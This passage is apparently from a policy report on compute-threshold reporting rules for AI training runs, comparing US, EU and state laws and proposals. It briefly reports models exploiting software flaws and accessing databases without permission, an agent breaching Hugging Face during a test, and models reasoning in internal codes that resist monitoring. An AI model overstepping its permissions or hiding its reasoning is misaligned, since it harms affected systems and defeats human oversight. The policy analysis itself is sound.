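The incentives differ too. ASRS is voluntary, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can avoid a penalty if the FAA has found no other violation in the previous five years. A developer would get no comparable benefit from a report that its provider had to file. A voluntary scheme would also produce poor statistics. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, ASRS is "not suitable for comparative statistical analysis" of changes in safety because people choose whether to report.

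NASA designed a separate survey of pilots and other aviation workers to help fill that gap. When the Associated Press asked for the data, NASA refused, partly to protect respondents' anonymity. At a 2007 congressional hearing, NASA's head, Michael Griffin, said that staff had not yet removed enough identifying detail. According to Insurance Journal (2007), Jon Krosnick, a researcher who had worked on the survey, thought a reader could identify pilots in only a "very small number of cases" and that the identifying details were easy to remove. Griffin agreed to publish the data after taking out references such as airline names and flight numbers. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* that this also removed essential data.

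The people involved had the same data and still disagreed about whether it was anonymous. A two-tier rule could avoid some of this disagreement by fixing in advance the minimum number of developers a report could have come from, and saying which fields the third party must blur when a report falls below that minimum. With only four possible developers, though, no single report could ever meet a minimum of five.

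### If the regulator can work out the name

The lower tier could be worth having even if officials can often guess the developer. Rivals and the public would not normally see the reports, and a company may care more about protection from rivals and the public than from a government office. The reports also contain so little that a thief who stole one and identified the developer would learn nothing about its data, methods or test results.

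Removing the developer's name from a report adds some protection if the file leaks, since the thief has to work out whose run it was. It gives little protection against a competitor, which probably knows better than any official who was renting which cluster at the time. The regulator could get much the same result by collecting named reports and keeping them confidential, and would find it easier to add up each developer's runs. The argument for using codes instead of names is then mainly practical, since they take little effort and keep names from staff who don't need them.

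In that case the lower tier offers confidentiality more than anonymity, and the law should describe it that way to developers. They could not rely on general privacy law. Heim and colleagues point out that rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect information about individuals and usually place fewer limits on information about companies. The reporting rule would need its own ban on identifying developers from coded reports, an exemption from public requests for government records, and penalties for officials who pass the reports on. In aviation, the FAA similarly promises not to seek information from NASA that might reveal who sent a report, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

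## What would full disclosure reveal, and who should see it?

Above 10^26 FLOP, the report includes the developer's name, which raises the question of who may read it. A regulator, a security agency, an outside auditor, other developers and the public could each use a full disclosure for a different purpose, and each could also do damage with it.

### What each reader could do with the report

A regulator needs the most complete version of the report, because it has to compare planned with actual compute, and one developer's tests with another's. A leak is the obvious danger, but political misuse is harder to guard against. A government that disliked a company could search its report for grounds to investigate, or let an embarrassing test result reach the press at a convenient moment.

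A security agency has a narrower use for full disclosure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where Fist and Khan work, wants the FBI, the NSA and the CIA to track spying on US AI companies and help the companies resist it. To do that, an agency needs to know where a valuable model is and how its developer protects it, but not what data it was trained on. Results of cyber tests would also show the agency which attacks to prepare for. An agency that conducts its own attacks might want the model for itself, and secrecy rules would make this hard for outsiders to discover.

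An independent auditor can read code and logs inside the company and report only its conclusions. This works if the auditor is competent and free to deliver bad news. One that relies on the developer for access, or for its fee, has a reason to be gentle. Auditors' tools are another weakness: AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

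Other developers would understand the report best. They could adopt a rival's better safety test or point out its poor security, but they could also copy its methods or bring forward a large training run after learning that it had planned one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind American AI, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. By that estimate, following American work saves them about seven months. They can follow it through theft, gossip and training on the answers of American models as well as through published techniques, so keeping reports confidential would protect only part of those seven months.

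The public includes outside scientists, investors and voters, and it can judge the regulator as well as the companies. But it can't check much of what companies publish. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and tested whether a reader could confirm each from the material released with it. Only 21% passed. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule) rated 412 claims in evaluation reports and model cards (short published descriptions of models). The evidence supported 38.1% of them well, but only 26.3% of the claims about safety. Both results depend on the scoring scale, and Chaudhury's sample is small. Still, a law that only required developers to publish would probably produce many statements that readers have to take on trust.

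### The case for making the research public

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario, makes the most ambitious case for openness. It recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 and make AI research public. Each country could see what the other was doing, and they would then discuss whether to ban anything that looked dangerous.

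Under Plan A, research data centres would keep models' parameters and some training data in a database that no human could read directly. Nearly everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning, would go into another database, from which anyone could request material. Members of the public could also buy time on the chips and run experiments on unfinished models. The data centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second to make the parameters harder to steal. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection would need more than 11 days to copy a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each.

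One argument for open research is that governments struggle to find advice that is both informed and disinterested, because the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that officials want to regulate. If research were open, academics and rival companies could examine a developer's safety case, and many more safety researchers could work on the newest models.

Openness would also weaken companies' incentive to make models more capable in ways that make them harder to monitor. For example, a company might be able to improve a model by letting it reason in an internal code instead of readable English. Today, each company has a reason to try this before a rival does. If rivals could copy the result immediately, each company would have much less to gain from trying.

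Plan A also treats openness as a protection against political misuse. If a company says the regulator is persecuting it and the regulator says it is enforcing the law, outsiders who can see the research can judge for themselves. They could also use the training records to trace a hidden instruction in a model, such as one to favour its maker or a government.

AI Futures Project accepts that a great deal would leak. Its rough guess is that secret projects would obtain about 67% of algorithmic progress under total openness, 47% if researchers work inside a secure site and auditors publish edited reports, and 14% if researchers and auditors can't leave the site or communicate with the outside. The group says it has no security expertise and would welcome better estimates. It also warns that companies might avoid research into their models' bad behaviour if they couldn't keep the results private.

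This much leakage is acceptable under Plan A because the US–China deal would limit the development of new algorithms. A national reporting rule comes with no such deal, so requiring the same openness would give away the research without slowing the AI race.

Even with a deal, publication could start disputes that nobody has a way to settle. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, discusses a scene set in 2031 in which a Chinese company gets early results on a model that keeps learning on the job. Companies and non-profits around the world quickly notice, and a frantic debate begins about whether to allow the work. The critique objects that Plan A has no procedure for resolving such a disagreement short of wholesale destruction.

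One part of Plan A is much closer to a reporting rule. It would require data centres that train AI to enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends this and the plan's other chip rules against the charge of mass surveillance. It compares them with American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection while most other people notice little. The comparison works well for the size of training runs, which is information about companies rather than the people who use their models.

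### Cotra's experience with asking companies

In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Ajeya Cotra likes the idea but doubts that governments could bring it about. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and had just led a study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the study.

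METR sent the companies a questionnaire, and every question needed an obvious connection to that risk. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than English, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact the information at their discretion. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all of it. When the group could finally talk to other researchers, those researchers raised many points the group had not considered.

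The upper tier's form would have the same weakness as METR's questionnaire, because its fields would reflect the risks its drafters already had in mind. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking for a plain account of how the developer trained the model and having the right to ask follow-up questions. Under total openness, nobody would have to guess in advance which facts will matter, and an outsider could check directly whether a company was following a rule.

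Cotra calls total openness "a very tall order" because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would sacrifice much of its lead over China. Cotra therefore expects more limited outside auditing, and is most hopeful about auditors who work inside the companies, though outsiders would then find it harder to know whether they can trust the AI systems.

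### The case for confidential filing

A report on one run would put fewer commercial secrets at risk than total openness, but a rival that learned the data mixture or the details of reinforcement learning could still skip expensive experiments. Companies also guard their computing contracts. Anthropic redacted its total computing spending commitment from the prospectus it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

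A company's wish for secrecy doesn't show that secrecy is in the public interest. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that Anthropic earns more than 40% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, yet does not disclose what it pays each. They argue that such gaps increase financial risk and that the US securities regulator should require more disclosure. An AI regulator should likewise decide which fields are confidential, rather than leave the choice to developers.

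Confidential filing may also make reports more candid, because a developer that expects its test results to become public has a reason to test less or to describe the results vaguely.

However, Sastry and colleagues warned that a central register would attract thieves. IFP expects companies' parameters and research findings to become more valuable to intelligence services, rivals and even AI agents as AI takes over more of the research. Publishing harmless facts removes the reason to steal them. The safest course for the most sensitive records is not to collect them. Developers could keep their code and detailed logs on their own premises, where an official or auditor could read them, and the register would hold only the conclusions.

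### Publishing how a company divides its compute

In late 2026, AI Futures Project developed a proposal that falls between total openness and a confidential file. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. These disclosures, known as VCAD, are meant to support pacing, the deliberate delay of more capable AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had earlier suggested a temporary pause during which companies might have to use all their compute to run existing models. Enforcing this rule would require knowing how each company uses its chips.

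Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, in chip-hours, with its owner or customer, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log also includes the code and datasets. For a job that runs a model, it includes the model, the amount of text and whether the output feeds back into training.
2. Staff and AI systems sort the jobs by use. Any job that helps make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimates how much of its capacity was idle.
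3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities, which it picks at random with a higher chance for larger projects.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland divides this into checking that the visible jobs match the published shares and checking that the company has no hidden computing elsewhere.

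In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, serving customers 19%, automated checks for misuse 4% and other research 4%, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% is work for customers that the company also uses in training. They want companies to publish these figures in documents where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial reports or under a dedicated law.

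Anthropic's prospectus already allows a rough version of this calculation. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion, or 27%, on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. These are shares of cost, not chip-hours, and they don't separate safety research from work on more capable models, which VCAD would do.

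A report on a single run shows how much compute went into one model, but leaves out small experiments, the production of training data and the company's use of its own models for research. Each of these jobs could stay below 10^25 FLOP, but together they could use more compute than the final run. Lifland argues that a rule that only delayed large runs would let software improvements accumulate. Progress could then come in a burst when the runs went ahead, and spies might steal the improvements in the meantime. If a company moved a large part of its chips from customers to research, VCAD would reveal the shift even if no single job crossed a threshold.

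Shares don't show growth, however. A company that doubled its chips and divided them as before would double the compute it used for research without changing any published percentage, so a regulator would need the total too. The shares also wouldn't show how a company had tested or protected a particular model.

VCAD's accuracy is also uncertain. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. The 6% figure is an estimate for an untried system, and in the blog version of the proposal Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any given detail.

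An error of 6% could still hide a very large run. If the figure means 6% of total compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could misreport the use of 60,000 of them. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about that many. VCAD would therefore be a useful addition to reports on single runs but a poor replacement for them.

### What the Institute for Progress would make compulsory

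IFP's August 2026 report, the full version of the recommendations by Fist and colleagues, covers much of the same information but would make only some of it mandatory to disclose. It recommends that companies voluntarily publish general findings about AI progress, such as scaling laws, and measurements of how well AI can do AI research. It also recommends that they voluntarily publish how far they have automated their own research, including how they divide their compute between training, other research and customers.

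IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable. Most leading companies in the United States and China probably know the general technical findings already, so publication would hardly change the balance between them. Figures on a particular company's automation are more sensitive, but IFP thinks the public interest in them is greater. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. OpenAI set a precedent for more openness in 2020, when it published details of GPT-3's design, training and data.

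The compulsory part of IFP's proposal would cover how companies manage the risks of automated research, what incidents occur, and the documents that describe how their models should behave. IFP would also protect whistleblowers. It supports the transparency provisions of the FRONTIER Act, a US bill of July 2026. The bill would require developers to publish a safety framework, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

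The voluntary part fits poorly with one of IFP's own criteria, that policy should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company that published its compute shares would inform rivals that published nothing, and a company with something to hide could stop publishing. This is a good reason to make disclosure of the shares compulsory once auditors have a method that works.

### What to publish and what to keep for the regulator

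A fact can be public at little cost if rivals already know it or could do little with it. It should stay with the regulator if it would help someone copy the model, attack its developer or misuse the model. California already splits its filings between the public and the state. For the upper tier, a reasonable division would be:

| Item | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the developer and model | Public | A product launch reveals them anyway |
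| Training compute, rounded, after training | Public | It shows the scale and rough cost of the run, but not how to build the model |
| Shares of the company's total compute | Public, after an audit | Broad percentages reveal no technical methods |
| Safety framework and intended behaviour of the model | Public | Outsiders can compare them with what the company does |
| Test results | Summary for the public, details for the regulator | Details could help people misuse the model or evade its safeguards |
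| Serious incidents | Regulator at once, public later | Early publication could expose a weakness before the developer fixes it |
| Planned dates, planned compute and expected capabilities | Regulator | Rivals could use them to time their own runs |
| Detailed data and model design | Regulator, or an auditor on site | They would help a rival copy the model |
| Security measures and, if needed, the cluster's location | Regulator and security agency | They would help a thief or saboteur |
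| Code and job logs | Auditor on site | A central copy would be an attractive target |

The public items need a publication deadline that doesn't depend on a product launch, because a company may use some models only internally. A deadline of, say, six months after training ends would give the developer time to finish its tests, but further fine-tuning should not postpone it.

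## Which laws already contain parts of this design?

Most of the upper tier, full disclosure, already appears in some law or bill, often with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. No law contains the lower tier, anonymised reporting. Laws that require reports on large models require them to name the developer, and nearly all of these laws make the developer, rather than the company that rents out the chips, responsible for reporting.

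### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order the "first living example" of a compute threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a training run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The order set this threshold so low because of what a biological model might help someone make. Later American laws did not include it.

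Section 4.2 of the order required much of what a full disclosure would contain: training plans, physical and computer security, who owned and held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

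The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. A company that wilfully refused could be fined $10,000, a trivial sum next to the cost of the training run, and its managers could be imprisoned for up to a year.

One part of the order resembled reporting by compute providers. It told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that rented chips to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. But the provider had to identify the customer, which the lower tier is designed to avoid.

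In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the quarterly reporting rule that Akin Gump summarised. Each company would send a short notice, and would then have 30 days to answer the department's detailed questions. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, but thought it required too little. Chaudhry asked for companies to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week, since quarterly reporting could leave them unreported for months. Chaudhry also asked for data centres to report the number and type of their chips, which would have let officials check developers' figures against a second source. The comment requested anonymity for the testers rather than the companies. Officials would see each tester's field, experience and ties to the company,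 and could judge the quality of the tests without knowing who had done them.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalised the rule.

### The EU's notification at 10^25

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold and an earlier deadline. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

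Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. The two weeks usually start before the model meets the condition. According to a recital to the Act, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, so they can know that a model will pass the threshold before training ends. In practice, the EU therefore has something close to the planning rule.

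After notification, Article 55 also requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce its systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but can withhold trade secrets.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

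The EU AI Act places lighter duties on developers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose from about 10^23 FLOP if it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must keep a technical file that records, among other things, the compute and training time, and must give the file to the Commission on request. This is the closest any law comes to the two-tier structure, with a light duty at one amount of compute and a heavy one at another. But the Commission sees the file only if it asks for it, so it must already know which company to ask.

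### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further than anything that has since become law in the United States. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have placed duties on developers, compute providers and auditors. A provider would have had to check the identity of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and keep records that the attorney general could request. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Its 2025 successor, SB 53, places duties only on developers, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as a pared-down version.

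SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past this threshold. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, and that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

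Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering such things as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers have more to do:

- They publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and they must follow it.
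- They add summaries of their risk assessments, and of any outside testers' part in them, to the report on each new model.
- They send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months.

The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could help to kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or to cause damage above $1 billion. Companies may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must say what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

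SB 53 uses compute to decide which companies it covers, but none of the documents it requires has to state how many operations a run took. Companies also don't have to file anything when a run starts or crosses 10^26 operations, so a state official who wanted to know how many such runs were under way would have to ask or guess. The confidential summaries are the part of the law most like the upper tier, because they can cover a model that the company never releases.

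Updating the threshold is also slow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise the definitions, but the final law instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature every year from 2027. The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object.

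New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it in 2026 to align it closely with SB 53, using the same compute threshold and revenue test. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with which large developers must register, starting in November 2026. The register will list companies by name, but not their training runs. Illinois has followed the Californian model in SB 315.

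### What California's first year has shown

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53 and similar laws. Under SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the means to check.

Ziosi and colleagues judge SB 53 "a critical first step", mainly for reasons of evidence. Many of the risks it addressed were hypothetical when it passed, but within a year models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. Governments may lock in the wrong rules if they regulate early and leave people exposed if they wait, so a law that mainly gathers information is a sensible way to start. The same argument supports a reporting rule on training runs.

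The verifying half is less developed. The study says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also describes some basic choices as still open, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The law had been in effect for only ten months when the study appeared, so it is early to judge its results.

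*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) identifies another weakness in the state laws, which require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. An upper tier could have the same problem. If nobody kept the logs, a regulator who questioned a compute figure a year after the run could not check it.

California has begun to fill these gaps. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state accredit organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires developers to have an audit. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would require audits. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens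 Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they call for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and for the state to have the power to order an emergency shutdown. Testing during training would bring California much nearer to the upper tier, but these are only recommendations.

### The bills in Congress

No federal statute requires developers to report large training runs, and Executive Order 14409 starts from models' capabilities rather than their training compute. Several bills would use compute as a criterion.

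The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act began in June 2026 as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, it would have regulated a single group of companies, those with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would have had to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to a centre in the Commerce Department. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that outside auditors would have checked the companies every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and that these requirements would have expired after three years.

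The draft was then broken up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills carrying most of the package had reached the House floor. The safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

The proposed FRONTIER Act has more steps than any of the laws in force. Its entry point is 10^26 operations, counting any later substantial modification, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. Further duties depend on its revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over 36 months, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. It would need an annual independent audit and would have to publish a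 redacted version of the report. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* by amuse on X. It would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety framework was good enough, including for models used only inside the company. The essay raises the concern that a handful of licensed assessors could become a bottleneck.

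The bill has changed since October. On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the text, of a new version. The first version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that stricter state laws would survive under the new one. A state that wanted to add an anonymised lower tier would probably have had trouble under the first version but could do so under the second. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version also adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

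The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill of 2025, would require by far the fullest disclosure. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), developers of systems above 10^26 operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model parameters. Developers that failed to comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. Holding all this material at the department would create the concentrated store of secrets that Sastry and colleagues warned about.

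The AI Kill Switch Act measures compute in dollars. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives its two tests: training that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and, for an operator that offers the system to others, at least $500 million in earnings from it the year before. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Unlike a threshold set in FLOP, this one would allow more compute as computing gets cheaper. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, so it might not have covered the breach that prompted it. In that case, an agent running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during a test.

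Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but bills not passed before the present Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for rules on frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### The laws beside the two-tier design

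| Instrument | Line | Who reports, and to whom | What and when | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tier design, lower tier | 10^25 FLOP | Compute provider to regulator | Coded report on hardware, duration, operations and type of job, when the run passes the line | Open | In no law |
| Two-tier design, upper tier | 10^26 FLOP | Developer to regulator | Named plan before the run; actual compute and test results after it | Open | Partly in the laws below |
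| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Developers and cluster owners to federal government | Plans, security, test results and cluster locations, on a continuing basis | $10,000 or a year in prison | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal | 10^26, and large clusters | Developers and cluster owners to Commerce Department | Quarterly notice looking six months ahead, then answers to questions | As above | Never final |
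| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer to European Commission | Named notification within two weeks; serious incidents later | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53, California | 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | Developer to public and Office of Emergency Services | Report at release; incidents within 15 days; large developers add a framework and quarterly risk summaries | $1 million per violation | In force |
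| RAISE Act, New York | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | Developer to public and state office | Registration and framework; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier models, on California's pattern | Developer to state | Safety incidents | – | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | Developer to public and Commerce Department | Framework, report at release, incidents; audit every six months | $1 million per violation per day | Draft, split into separate bills |
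| FRONTIER Act | 10^26; two further steps by revenue and AI spending | Developer to public and Commerce Department | Report at release; incidents within 72 hours; framework and audits for larger companies | Civil or criminal | In House committee, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of compute; $500 million earned from the system | Operator to Homeland Security Department | Incidents within 15 days | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order | In House committee |
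| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | Developer to Department of Energy | Any material the testing programme requests | At least $1 million a day | Senate bill, not passed |

California's law and the FRONTIER Act use one compute threshold to decide which models are covered, then sort companies by size. A company that is already covered can make its next training run ten times larger without taking on new duties. The EU has two compute thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and a developer that scales up its training past the second moves to a different set of duties regardless of its revenue. The two-tier design follows the EU's pattern with higher thresholds.

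This difference affects the 120-day run described earlier, which performs 10^24 FLOP a day and ends at 1.2 × 10^26. If the developer plans to sell the model in the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10^25. Even if it realised this only when the run crossed that threshold on day 10, the deadline would be day 24. Under California's SB 53, the company counts as a frontier developer from day 1, but it doesn't have to report anything about the run when it starts, when it passes 10^25 on day 10 or when it reaches 10^26 on day 100. The first document it must publish about the model is due at release. If the company keeps the model for its own staff, the state may see only a confidential summary of the risks, and only if the company's revenue is above $500 million. A run planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 would require the same EU notification but no filing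 under SB 53.

The upper tier would add one important requirement to American law, a notice tied to a particular training run. The lower tier would be entirely new there, since it would cover runs below 10^26 and require providers to report them.

The closest thing to anonymised reporting in these laws is a yearly report on safety incidents, which California's Office of Emergency Services must publish from 2027 with the information anonymised and aggregated. The office still knows which company reported each incident, just as a statistics agency knows who supplied its data.

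European law would also weaken the anonymity of an American lower tier. If a provider sent the US government a coded report on a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer sold the model in Europe, the developer would have to give its name to the European Commission. The model would normally appear on the Commission's public list, and anyone holding the coded report could then compare the run's size and dates with the models listed there.

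## How is training compute counted, and who can check the figure?

Both tiers depend on training compute, which developers and compute providers have to estimate, either from the model's design or from the chips used to train it. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. That is close enough to tell a run of 10^24 FLOP from one of 10^26, but a run near a threshold could fall on either side of it.

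### Estimating from the model and from the chips

The first method turns the earlier rule of thumb, about six operations per parameter for each token, into a formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, using each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes about four operations per parameter: two to carry the error back through the model and two to calculate the change to the parameter. "Frozen" parameters, which the developer holds fixed, need only four operations instead of six because no change to them is calculated, according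 to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Both N and D are easy to misread. In models that use only some of their parameters at a time, N is much smaller than the advertised size. D counts a token again each time the model processes it. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the example of a model that was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion.

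The formula omits some of the computation needed to relate distant words in long texts. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The difference is about 6%, but it would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

The second method, which providers would use for anonymised reports, starts from the hardware:

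C = chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chips' rated speed, and utilisation is the share of it that they achieve. The share is typically 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The Commission applies the formula to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on A100 chips. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the result is about 10^23 FLOP.

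Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts operations the same way whatever their precision, so a run has the same FLOP total in either format, but it needs about half the chip-hours in 8-bit. A provider that assumes the wrong format when converting chip-hours to FLOP could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

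### A run that ends near the upper threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens:

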